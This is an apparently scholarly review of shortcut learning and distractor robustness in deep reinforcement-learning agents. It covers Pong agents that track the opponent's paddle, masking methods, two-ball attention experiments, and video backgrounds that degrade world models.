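The maze study, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026), attributes PPO's grouping by best move to the policy gradient, which "evidently dominated" the critic's signal in the shared encoder. In support, Halvagal and colleagues note that PPO's critic learned a less accurate value function than DQN did. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients would test the explanation directly, but they don't report them.

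The critic seems to have had more influence on the shared encoder in Procgen than in the maze. In Procgen, the shared encoder kept more level information than the separate actor's encoder but less than the separate critic's. The researchers rescaled Procgen returns to a standard size, so value errors may have been larger than in the maze. The maze also had only one layout, so neither loss could favour features that distinguish levels.

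The studies also measured different things. An encoder could store value in a few small components of its vector, while the best move determines most of the similarity between vectors. The maze analysis would then show vectors grouped by action, but a measure of mutual information could still detect the value.

Training PPO in the maze with separate encoders for the actor and critic would help explain why it differs from DQN. If the critic's encoder grouped homomorphic squares as DQN's did, the policy gradient was probably overriding that grouping in the shared encoder. If it didn't, the difference would have to come from something more specific than having a value loss, such as DQN having to predict a value for every action.

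## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The computer opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball up and down with its paddle, so the paddle's height is usually close to the ball's. An agent can therefore return the ball by matching the opponent's height while largely ignoring the ball's. This is a shortcut like the background in Ninja, except that it helps the agent choose actions, not predict value.

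Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found evidence that PPO agents follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. Most of the research on this shortcut comes from their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The group later tested six algorithms on altered versions of 17 Atari games and concluded that agents rely on shortcuts "regardless of the algorithm".

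### How the opponent's paddle predicts the ball

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 60 pixels, and the ball reaches the agent's side at a height of 110. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball across the screen and is also near 110 when the ball arrives, so an agent that copies the paddle's height is in the right place. If the opponent instead freezes at 60 after hitting the ball, an agent that follows the ball plays as before, but the agent that copies the opponent waits at 60 and misses by about three paddle lengths.

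Delfosse and colleagues tested agents against this "lazy" opponent and against a hidden one that keeps playing but doesn't appear on the screen. When they hid the opponent, an ordinary PPO agent that had scored highly couldn't catch the ball.

They discovered the problem with agents whose decisions people can read. These agents first list the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours, then compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network trained with PPO chooses actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree. In Pong, the agent could base its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers corrected this by removing the opponent's position from the distance relation and retraining the agent, which then had to use the ball.

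Saliency maps had not revealed this shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle may still need the ball's horizontal position to know when the ball will arrive. The maps show that the ball matters, but not whether its vertical position does.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of these games isn't public, so *HackAtari*, the tool behind these tests, overwrites the console's memory while a game runs. Pong stores the opponent's position in two memory cells, but the game immediately overwrites any change to one of them, so the tool has to edit the other. To create the lazy opponent, the tool compares the ball's position at successive steps. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it resets the opponent to the height at which the opponent hit the ball.

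The 2024 version offered 50 variations of 16 games. Its developers trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on either the original or the changed game, and also tested at least three people per game. These are some of the average scores:

| Change | PPO, original game | Same PPO agents, changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
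| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing, player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −12.6 means the agent won about 8 points, compared with about 1 for random play. The agent still returned some balls, which suggests it didn't depend entirely on the shortcut. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the changed game is no harder to learn.

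In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents scored zero on the changed games even when they were trained on them, so the zeros don't show that a misleading cue on the screen caused the failure. In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards her joey and also earns points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes an easy source of points, and the zero shows that PPO never learned to reach the joey.

Another group has since used the tool to test colour changes more thoroughly. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests of PPO agents and agents built on pretrained models in Breakout, with all 25 combinations of five paddle and five brick colours.

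### Six algorithms on simplified games

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, published in May 2025, the Darmstadt researchers created 32 game variations that they expected to be no harder than the originals. Some changes were visual, such as painting the cars in Freeway black. Others affected play, such as stopping the cars, removing enemies or shifting the shields in Space Invaders by a few pixels.

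Four of the algorithms were value-based: DQN; C51, which predicts a distribution of returns; M-DQN, which adds an entropy term to the reward; and i-DQN, which learns a sequence of value functions at once. PPO and IMPALA were the policy-gradient algorithms. All agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and then each played 30 episodes of every version.

The researchers measured each change in score relative to random play:

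$$PC = \frac{(M_{changed} - R_{changed}) - (M_{original} - R_{original})}{|M_{original} - R_{original}|}$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play on the same version. A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent does no better than random. For example, DQN's Pong score fell from 39.6 points above random to 5.6 points above it, a change of −86%.

A month earlier, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues had tested three of these algorithms against the lazy opponent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025). The table gives both sets of Pong scores. The medians come from applying the formula to the May study's raw scores on 14 games, each with one variation. They leave out Bowling because the study lists a random agent's score on the original game as 63, while an earlier paper gives 23.

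| Algorithm | Family | Pong, ordinary → lazy opponent (April) | Pong, ordinary → lazy opponent (May) | Median change over 14 games (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value-based | 21 → 3 | 19 → −15 | −96% |
| C51 | Value-based | 21 → 18 | 5 → −13 | −100% (9 games) |
| M-DQN | Value-based | – | 20 → −16 | −94% |
| i-DQN | Value-based | – | 19 → −18 | −95% |
| PPO | Policy-gradient | 21 → −4 | 18 → −15 | −97% |
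| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | – | 9 → 6 | −85% |

The May study also combined the results from all 17 games into one score relative to expert human players. This score fell for every algorithm, and only IMPALA's remained above expert level.

### Do the algorithms fail alike?

DQN and PPO failed almost equally, both in Pong and across the games, so these results are not evidence that either family handles simplified games better in general.

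The algorithms differ on particular games, though. IMPALA's Pong score barely changed against the lazy opponent, and the confidence intervals before and after overlap. In Fishing Derby, where the variation moved the fish to different sides, IMPALA's score fell from 34 to 27 and i-DQN's from 32 to 20, while the other four algorithms fell to between −84 and −98. IMPALA uses a policy-gradient loss and i-DQN doesn't, so that loss can't explain why both kept most of their score.

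The researchers suggest that IMPALA benefits from its distributed data collection, its correction for slightly outdated data and its smoother policy updates. Its larger network could also help. According to the main text, PPO used the standard network, but according to the appendix, it used an IMPALA-style encoder. If the appendix is right, the encoder alone can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO. The IMPALA agents also came from a different source and were much weaker than the PPO agents at ordinary Pong.

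C51's results complicate the claim that the failure occurs regardless of algorithm. It scored 18 against the lazy opponent in the April paper and −13 in the May paper, although both papers took their C51 agents from the same public collection. They may have used different saved copies. Their test settings also differed, because in the May paper the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one a quarter of the time, whereas Blüml and colleagues turned this off. Under the May settings, C51 scored only 5 even in ordinary Pong. Whether an agent appears to take the shortcut can therefore depend on how researchers run the test.

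Small details of how a game is simplified can also reverse which algorithm appears more robust. The May study stopped the cars in Freeway in two ways, both of which make crossing the road trivial. In the version that left the cars at the edge of the screen, M-DQN scored 40 and IMPALA 11. In the other version, M-DQN scored 0.4 and IMPALA 35.

Turning all the bricks red in Breakout hardly affected DQN, which scored 123 before the change and 144 after. PPO also kept its score, but i-DQN fell from 259 to 103. In the four-algorithm comparison described earlier, new brick colours ruined DQN's play. The choice of colour may explain the difference, since the agents see only brightness and one row of bricks is red to begin with. Turning the paddle and ball red was far more damaging, cutting both DQN and PPO to 4 points and IMPALA from 303 to 76.

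The evidence supports the claim that all six algorithms often fail on simplified games. It doesn't show that they all learn the same shortcuts, or even that they all follow the opponent's paddle in Pong.

### People on the same games

To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited about 130 people online for 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15.

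People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. The average went from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo without enemies, and from 2,626 to 12,192 in Seaquest without enemies. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The researchers suggest that fatigue, or routes memorised in the first maze, may explain the drop in Ms. Pac-Man.

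The comparison shows that most of the changes don't make a game harder for people. It is less informative about how much better people adapt than agents, because everyone played the changed version last, after more practice. The players were also beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas an agent scoring 19 out of 21 in Pong has little.

In Pong, people improved from −15.2 to −12.2, a gain of 55% by the study's formula but only three points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Against the lazy opponent, DQN and PPO both scored −15, only a little worse than people. The agents lost a skill that these players never had, so the remarkable result is the agents' drop in score rather than the gap between agents and people afterwards.

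### Unfamiliar input or a learned shortcut

A lower score against the lazy opponent could come from unfamiliar screens rather than from reliance on a shortcut. This opponent introduces no new shapes or colours, but it produces combinations of ball and paddle positions that rarely occur in ordinary play.

Agents that receive object coordinates help distinguish between these explanations. Blüml and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a list of numbers describing the objects in the last two frames instead of on images. Recolouring had no effect on its score in Boxing (100 in both versions) and almost none in Breakout (49 and 47). Against the lazy opponent, its Pong score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible. With the opponent hidden, it scored −20.9.

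This rules out strange pixels as the cause of the coordinate agent's failure. The agent still received the ball's correct position when it played the lazy opponent. Only the opponent's behaviour had changed, so the agent's play must have depended on the opponent.

The result doesn't prove that the agent ignored the ball. A network that uses the positions of both the ball and the opponent's paddle might also fail when they appear in combinations that never occurred in training. When the opponent is hidden, the numbers that replace its position may also be unfamiliar. But some of the agents that Blüml and colleagues trained on masked images played almost perfectly against the same lazy and hidden opponents, so unfamiliar combinations don't disrupt every agent.

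A more direct test would keep the ball's path fixed, place the opponent at different heights, and record where the agent's paddle goes. The agent's paddle should move up and down with the opponent's if the agent is following it, but not if the agent is merely confused. *JAXtari* (2026) cites earlier results on simplified games as evidence of shortcut learning. It also provides Atari games rebuilt from scratch so that researchers can edit objects directly, which should make tests like this easier.

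Failures after colour changes, by contrast, probably do come from how the networks process an unfamiliar image. In Boxing, turning the player red reduced the scores of all six algorithms in the May study from at least 77 points to below zero, but colour made no difference to the coordinate agent. An average over all the simplified games therefore combines failures with different causes, including the missing rewards in Kangaroo.

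### Masking everything except the objects

Blüml and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by removing the background. Their method draws a box around each object and blacks out everything else before the image reaches an ordinary convolutional network. In their experiments the boxes came from OCAtari, a tool that identifies objects using the game's memory, so the results don't show how well the method would work with an error-prone object detector.

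The study compared several kinds of mask. Object masks keep each object's appearance, while binary masks replace every object with a white box. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image. All the agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames on the original games, with three seeds each.

| Change | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
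|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 |
| Pong, hidden opponent | – | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

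Binary masks and planes protect agents against colour changes because the network never receives the objects' colour or brightness. Object masks keep that information, and agents trained with them still lost nearly half their score when the paddle and ball in Breakout changed colour.

The improvement in Pong is harder to explain because every mask still shows the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks learn to use whichever feature is easiest to extract. They argue that masking, together with the way convolutional filters respond to small areas, leads the agent to use the ball, the object that touches its paddle. Pong's background is plain, so a mask removes little information, but it may make the small ball stand out more.

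The protection that masks give in Pong varies. With binary masks, the confidence interval for the score against the lazy opponent ran from −2 to 20, so some of the three agents may have learned the shortcut while others didn't. The May study found a similar benefit under its own settings. Agents with object masks and agents with binary masks each scored 12 against the lazy opponent, while ordinary PPO agents scored −15.

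Masking did little to help agents cope with changes to a game's rules or layout. In Freeway, stopping the cars ruined the scores of both masked and unmasked agents, perhaps because both had learned to time their crossings to the usual traffic. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, the mask hides the river. The masked agents still matched ordinary PPO on the original course, and Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's shape through play. When the river was made straight, the ordinary agent lost only 15% of its score. The masked agents lost about two thirds, apparently because they could not see the banks and had memorised the original course.

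## A second ball in Pong that earns nothing

The opponent's paddle in Atari Pong is a useful cue only because the game makes it follow the ball. To control relationships like this, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf wrote their own versions of Pong with one or two balls and different rewards, which they first described in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024). The Breakout attention study, which Beylier later led, extended these experiments. In one version the second ball earns nothing, yet agents trained on that version kept paying attention to the second ball and sometimes hit it.

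### Three sets of rules

| | One ball | Unrewarded second ball | Rewarded second ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ball passes the opponent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| First ball passes the agent | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agent hits the second ball | – | 0 | +1 |
| Second ball passes the agent | – | 0 | −1 |
| Second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle | – | Yes | No |
| Points the agent needs to win | 21 | 21 | 41 |

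In all three versions, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the first ball. Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents per version through training and compared 50 finished agents per version, using attention profiles computed as in the Breakout study. They trained every agent with A2C, so the experiment can't show whether value-based agents would treat the second ball differently.

### How attention developed during training

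In every version, attention was highest first on the displayed scores, then on the ball or balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and finally on the agent's own paddle. Attention to the agent's own paddle rose late in training, at about the time the agent's results improved.

The start of this sequence may have little to do with learning, because attention profiles are biased towards large objects. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it received a larger share of attention even before training. Attention to the paddles fell during training, and the agents finished learning after about 2 million steps instead of 3 million.

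Changing the ball's speed is a cleaner test because every object looks the same. With a faster ball and paddles at their normal speed, agents took about 4 million steps to learn and ended up attending more to their own paddle than to the opponent's. This suggests that a task's difficulty can change what an agent attends to, although each setting had only three agents.

### Which ball the agents attended to and hit

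Fully trained agents in the one-ball and unrewarded-ball versions focused most of their attention on the first ball. In the rewarded-ball version, agents attended slightly more to the second ball than to the first. The profiles of agents from the two-ball versions separated almost completely, with an $R$ of 0.97 and the same minimum p-value of 0.01 as in the Atari games.

Beylier and colleagues conclude that the reward structure shaped the agents' attention, but the two versions also differ in how the second ball moves and how many points the agent needs to win. Comparing versions that differ only in reward would isolate its effect. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reward affects attention in simulated driving. It compared agents trained with a complete reward to agents trained with a minimal one, and in several scenarios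 the correlation between attention and risk had opposite signs in the two groups.

To connect attention with behaviour, Beylier and colleagues tested 20 agents per version on 100 trials. In each trial, two balls reached the agent's side at once, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one. Agents most often hit the ball they attended to more. Agents from the unrewarded-ball version mainly hit the first ball but sometimes hit the second, even though that meant missing the rewarded one.

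The agents formed two clusters, one for each two-ball version. This is limited evidence for a link between attention and choice, because training on different rewards could change both without either causing the other. The evidence would be stronger if, among agents trained on the same version, those with more attention on the second ball also hit it more often.

In the two-ball test, the displayed score also affected which ball some agents chose. In the 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues had noticed that agents from the rewarded-ball version attended to the score more than other agents did, so they repeated the 100 trials with all 861 combinations of displayed scores, using 50 agents. Some agents mostly hit the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second. Others changed their preference depending on whether the opponent's score was above or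 below 10. Because the researchers changed the score directly, this is better evidence that these agents rely on it than the attention profiles alone. The score shows how close the game is to ending, and therefore how much reward remains, so it isn't a distractor in this game.

### The colour swap

The first ball was light grey and the second was yellow. To test whether colour had influenced the profiles, Beylier and colleagues swapped the colours and trained 20 new agents per version. Agents still attended more to the first ball in the unrewarded-ball version and more to the second in the rewarded-ball version. The preference therefore came from the rules of the game rather than the balls' colours.

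The swap was a small change, however, because the game converts its images to greyscale. With the usual conversion formula, the light grey ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball 226, so brightness is a weak cue for telling them apart. An agent could instead identify the first ball as the one level with the opponent's paddle.

The study's main text also says that swapping the colours did not change which ball the agents chose to hit. But the appendix it cites reports attention profiles, not choices, from agents trained with the swapped colours from the start. Swapping the colours after training would test whether agents use brightness to decide which ball to hit.

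### Is the unrewarded ball really a distractor?

The unrewarded ball's position can indicate where the first ball is, even though the unrewarded ball seems to be a distractor. Moving the unrewarded ball would not change where the agent should put its paddle or how much reward it can expect.

At the start of each rally, both balls leave the middle of the screen in the same horizontal direction, chosen at random, and in opposite vertical directions. They move 4 pixels sideways and 2 pixels up or down per frame on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. After five frames, both are 20 pixels to the same side of the centre, one 10 pixels above it and the other 10 pixels below. Until one of them hits a paddle, their positions are therefore related by

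$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad y_1 = 84 - y_2$$

An agent that saw only the second ball could work out exactly where the first one was. This is an inference from the published rules, and Beylier and colleagues don't report testing it.

The second ball is therefore a redundant cue at the start of a rally, not an irrelevant one. An irrelevant cue provides no information about the right action. A redundant cue does provide information, but the agent can also get it from something else on the screen. Using mutual information, with $X$ for the cue, $Y$ for the first ball's position and direction, and $A^*$ for the right action, the difference is

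| | $I(X;A^*)$ | $I(X;A^*\mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant cue | More than 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent's paddle starts in the middle and the correct move is up in half of all rallies and down in the other half. The second ball's height then provides one bit of information about the correct move, the same bit that the first ball's height provides. If the second ball's starting vertical direction were chosen independently of the first ball's, its height would provide no information about the correct move.

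Training discourages an agent from responding to an irrelevant cue, because doing so sometimes leads to a worse move and less reward. Relying on a redundant cue doesn't reduce the reward while the relationship holds, and the agent fails only when something breaks that relationship, as the lazy opponent does in Pong.

In this game the relationship lasts about ten frames, the time the balls take to cross half the screen. Ten frames may be a small part of a long rally between skilled players, but an untrained agent often loses the rally when the first ball reaches its side. The second ball is therefore most informative early in training, when the encoder's features are forming.

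This could explain why the agents kept paying attention to the second ball, but it less easily explains why they hit it, because an agent that used the mirror relationship correctly would move away from the second ball. The similar brightness of the two balls may be a better explanation, because features that respond to one would also respond to the other. Hitting the second ball also does no harm when the first ball is far away, so training rarely penalises the habit. Some of the hits may also be accidental, with the second ball arriving where the paddle already happens to be.

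Training new agents with a second ball whose starting height and direction are independent of the first ball's would show whether redundancy matters. If the new agents didn't attend to the second ball, the mirrored start would be the likely reason the original agents did. If their attention to it stayed the same, they would be attending to a ball that carries no information about the right move.

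Researchers could also test existing agents by keeping the first ball's path fixed and moving only the second. An agent that mistakes the second ball for a target should move towards it. An agent that uses it as a mirror image should move the opposite way, and one that ignores it should play as before.

### A simulated arm that presses buttons

Beylier and colleagues also studied redundant cues using a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints. PPO agents controlled the muscles and received both camera images and proprioception, meaning numbers such as the arm's joint angles, velocities and muscle forces.

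In the button task, a display shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the button of the same colour. The four buttons stay in the same places, so an agent can learn how to bend the arm to reach each one. It needs vision to read the display, but not to find the buttons. The agents attended mainly to proprioception, although the share of attention on vision grew as they learned to press the right button.

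In another task, agents use a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Their attention to proprioception rose as they learned to reach the joystick, and their attention to vision rose later, when the reward depended on getting the car into the marked area. The agents can't work out the car's position from the angle of the arm, so they need the image. In both tasks, attention within proprioception also shifted from the arm's accelerations to its velocities.

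It is hard to compare an agent's shares of attention to vision and proprioception, because an image has thousands of pixels while proprioception is a much shorter list of numbers. Beylier and colleagues therefore changed the button task and measured attention to one part of the image. They trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random during training. When the buttons move, the agent can't rely on a memorised arm position and has to see where the button is.

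| | Fixed buttons | Moving buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image of the buttons needed? | No | Yes |
| Attention to the buttons | Lower | Higher ($p = 0.009$) |
| Average score | 76.4 | −4.5 |

The difference in attention was large, about 1.3 standard deviations after 50 million steps. Gradient maps also showed higher average attention to the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

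Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents with fixed buttons had overfitted to redundant information. The low score with moving buttons doesn't test this, because it comes from agents that trained with moving buttons and never learned the task well, rather than from skilled agents whose buttons suddenly moved. The gap in skill also makes it harder to compare the agents' attention, since the extra attention to the buttons might partly reflect unfinished learning.

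Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would directly test for overfitting. An agent that kept reaching for the old positions would be relying on memorised movements. Hiding the buttons in the image without moving them would show whether the agent used their appearance at all.

### Brightness, contrast and moving distractors

Members of the same group later studied how the brightness of objects affects such agents. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents in 247 configurations to use a simulated arm to point at a target or track a moving one. They varied the brightness of the target and arm, the background, and a distractor with the same shape as the target. The images were greyscale, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

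Without a distractor, agents learned to point in every combination, with success rates between 70% and 100%. Adding a stationary distractor hurt performance when its brightness was close to the target's. In the pointing task, brightness was the only way to tell the two apart. When the distractor moved, agents could identify it by its motion, and brightness made little difference.

Selder and colleagues then tested the trained agents at brightness levels they had not seen. Agents performed best when the order of brightness stayed the same, for example when the target was still darker than the background. The exact levels mattered less. Agents trained with black objects were an exception and often failed after small changes in brightness.

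Agents trained with black objects on a black background scored highest in both tasks but were also the least robust. Selder and colleagues suggest that agents trained with black may learn a shortcut, treating every pixel that isn't black as an object. That could work for bright objects on a black background, but it doesn't explain success when everything is black. A completely black target would then be invisible, so the image may have contained some other trace of it, such as a highlight. Removing the target from the image would show whether the agents needed to see it.

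Most configurations had only one training run. The researchers repeated their first pointing experiments with three random seeds and found little variation, but they didn't repeat the conditions with distractors. They also didn't compute attention profiles, so the study shows how changes in brightness affect performance but not which objects the agents attended to.

The moving distractor in the tracking task has the same problem as the second ball in Pong. Selder and colleagues made it mirror the target's motion while staying a minimum distance away, so its position carries information about the target's position. Agents may have tracked well with a moving distractor partly because this information helped them. Giving the distractor an independent path would remove this help and test how well the agents handle irrelevant motion.

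## Video backgrounds and other visual distractions in control tasks

A video playing behind a simulated robot is irrelevant to how the robot should move, but it can take up most of the image, far more than the few pixels of the unrewarded ball in Pong. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) measured how much video backgrounds and changes in colour and camera position reduce agents' performance. Later studies found that the reduction depends partly on the training objective, because some agents learn to reproduce the whole image while others learn only from reward.

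### The suite and its scores

The Distracting Control Suite extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. An episode is worth at most 1,000 points. The original suite shows each robot from a constant view against a plain background. The extension changes the picture but leaves the physics alone, at two standard levels of difficulty:

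| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Change in camera angle | Up to 9° | Up to 18° |
| Camera distance, relative to normal | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Change in each colour channel | Up to 10% of its range | Up to 20% of its range |
| Number of background videos | 4 | 8 |

In the fixed version of each level, the distractions change only between episodes. In the moving version, they also change during an episode.

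Stone and colleagues trained two off-policy algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and QT-Opt, which is value-based. They trained each in three ways: on unaltered images, with one random crop of each image (RAD), and with an average over two crops (DrQ). The table gives average scores over six tasks after 500,000 steps.

| Agent | No distractions | Easy, fixed | Easy, moving | Medium, fixed | Medium, moving |
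|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Even at the easy level with fixed distractions, QT-Opt with RAD lost 61% of its score and SAC with RAD lost 78%. At the medium level with moving distractions, they lost 87% and 89%. That left them barely ahead of "blind" agents, whose camera pointed away from the robot.

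With cropping, SAC and QT-Opt scored about the same on plain images, but QT-Opt did better with distractions. SAC's encoder, like MaDi's, learns only from the critic's errors, so this result doesn't compare value-based encoders with policy-gradient ones.

The distractions did more harm together than their separate effects suggest. In the easy, moving version, QT-Opt with DrQ kept 84% of its score when only the camera changed, 93% when only the colours changed and 83% when only the background changed. With all three, it kept 33%, whereas it would have kept about 65% (0.84 × 0.93 × 0.83) if the effects were independent. The combined score was lower than the product in all 16 comparisons that Stone and colleagues list. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that an agent with a moving camera needs landmarks to work out where the robot is, and a video background hides them. In four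 of the six tasks, the video also shows through the floor, which is mostly or fully transparent.

Stone and colleagues also tested agents that had trained only on plain images. The best of these agents lost half their score when colour changes were set to 0.6 or camera changes to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a video blended into the background at less than 10% strength was enough to halve their score too. Training with colour changes hardly improved robustness to them. Training with videos helped more. As the number of training videos grew, scores on new videos rose and then levelled off, while scores on the training videos fell.

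These scores date from January 2021, so they don't show the limit of current agents. In 2024, Grooten and colleagues reported that their method matched or beat earlier ones on the suite. More recent work doesn't always use the same test. For example, in *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) tested robot-arm agents on another benchmark, RL-ViGen, so their scores can't be compared directly with these.

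### What a world model has to reproduce

SAC and QT-Opt are model-free, like DQN and PPO. They learn values or actions without learning to predict what the world will look like. A model-based agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and can then train its policy on sequences the network generates.

Dreamer is a widely used agent of this kind. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, give its objective for training the world model. Written as a loss, it is

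$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln q(o_t|s_t) - \ln q(r_t|s_t) + \beta\,KL\big[p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,q(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]\Big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the image and $s_t$ is the model's internal state, the vector from which the policy chooses actions. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the image from that state, and the second penalises errors in predicting the reward. The third penalises information in the state that the model could not have predicted from the previous state and action. With the usual assumption of Gaussian errors, the reconstruction term is a squared error summed over the pixels, plus a constant:

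$$-\ln q(o_t|s_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (\hat{o}_{t,i} - o_{t,i})^2 + \text{constant}$$

The loss gives every pixel equal weight, whether it shows the robot's foot or a passing car. Fu and colleagues report that video backgrounds replaced 63% of the pixels in the Walker task, 77% in Hopper and 83% in Cheetah. A 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels, so in Cheetah about 3,400 show the video and about 700 show the cheetah and the ground. Reducing the average error per pixel by a given amount therefore lowers the loss nearly five times as much in the background as in the rest of the image.

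A model-free agent can learn to use the background, as PPO did in Ninja, but only where doing so reduces errors in predicted value. Its value loss doesn't reward it for reproducing the background.

Fu and colleagues tested whether limited capacity was the problem by training Dreamer with a world model of the normal size, one with half as many parameters and one with twice as many. On plain Cheetah images, size made little difference, so even the smallest model could represent the cheetah well enough. With videos behind the cheetah, all three did much worse, but larger models did better than smaller ones. This would be expected if the video took up capacity that the model needed to represent the cheetah.

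White noise is another check. It changes constantly, but a model can't predict it, so storing it in the internal state increases the third term of the loss. The scores are averages for agents trained and tested on the same kind of background. Fu and colleagues proposed TIA.

| Task | Dreamer, white noise | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 770 | 184 | 596 |
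| Walker Run | 738 | 520 | 625 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 326 | 557 |

On plain images, Dreamer scored 728 in Walker Run and 876 in Cheetah Run, so noise did little or no harm in Walker Run and moderate harm in Cheetah Run. Videos did much more harm in all three tasks. Dreamer also did worse in Cheetah Run with 16 background videos than with 737, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it may have been memorising the smaller set. A background seems to harm a world model most when the model can learn it.

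### A background controlled by the agent's own actions

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) took this idea to its extreme with a background that was complicated but completely predictable. They used 2,500 backgrounds, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The time elapsed in the episode (625 values) and the agent's previous action (sorted into four groups) determined which grid appeared. A world model that memorised this rule could reproduce every background perfectly without learning anything about how to move.

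Hutson and colleagues compared the model-free agent DrQv2 with five model-based agents, using three runs per task. The model-based agents include DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, and PSP, the researchers' own method. Another, DreamerPro, learns to match images to learned prototypes instead of reconstructing them. Denoised MDP divides its internal state according to what the agent can control and what affects the reward.

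| Agent | Cheetah: plain | Cheetah: video | Cheetah: predictable | Hopper: plain | Hopper: video | Hopper: predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 (model-free) | 736 | 364 | 565 | 753 | 781 | 210 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 | 867 | 174 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 | 890 | 562 | 4 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 | 298 | 201 | 1 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 | 898 | 13 | 2 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 | 866 | 418 | 129 |

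In Cheetah, DrQv2 scored 23% lower with the predictable background than in the plain version of the task, and DreamerV3 scored 70% lower. DreamerV3's reconstructions reproduced the coloured squares accurately, but the cheetah was blurred or missing. Its score fell so far because its policy acts on the model's internal state and can't use the position of a leg that the state doesn't represent.

The Hopper results are less clear. DrQv2 averaged 210 over three runs with a standard deviation of 354, which means that one run learned the task and the other two almost completely failed. Still, none of the 12 runs of the four existing model-based agents learned it.

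DreamerPro doesn't reconstruct pixels, so its failure suggests that pixel reconstruction is only part of the problem. Any objective that rewards a model for representing whatever is predictable could have the same weakness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, because DrQv2 differs from Dreamer in other ways, such as training on randomly shifted images.

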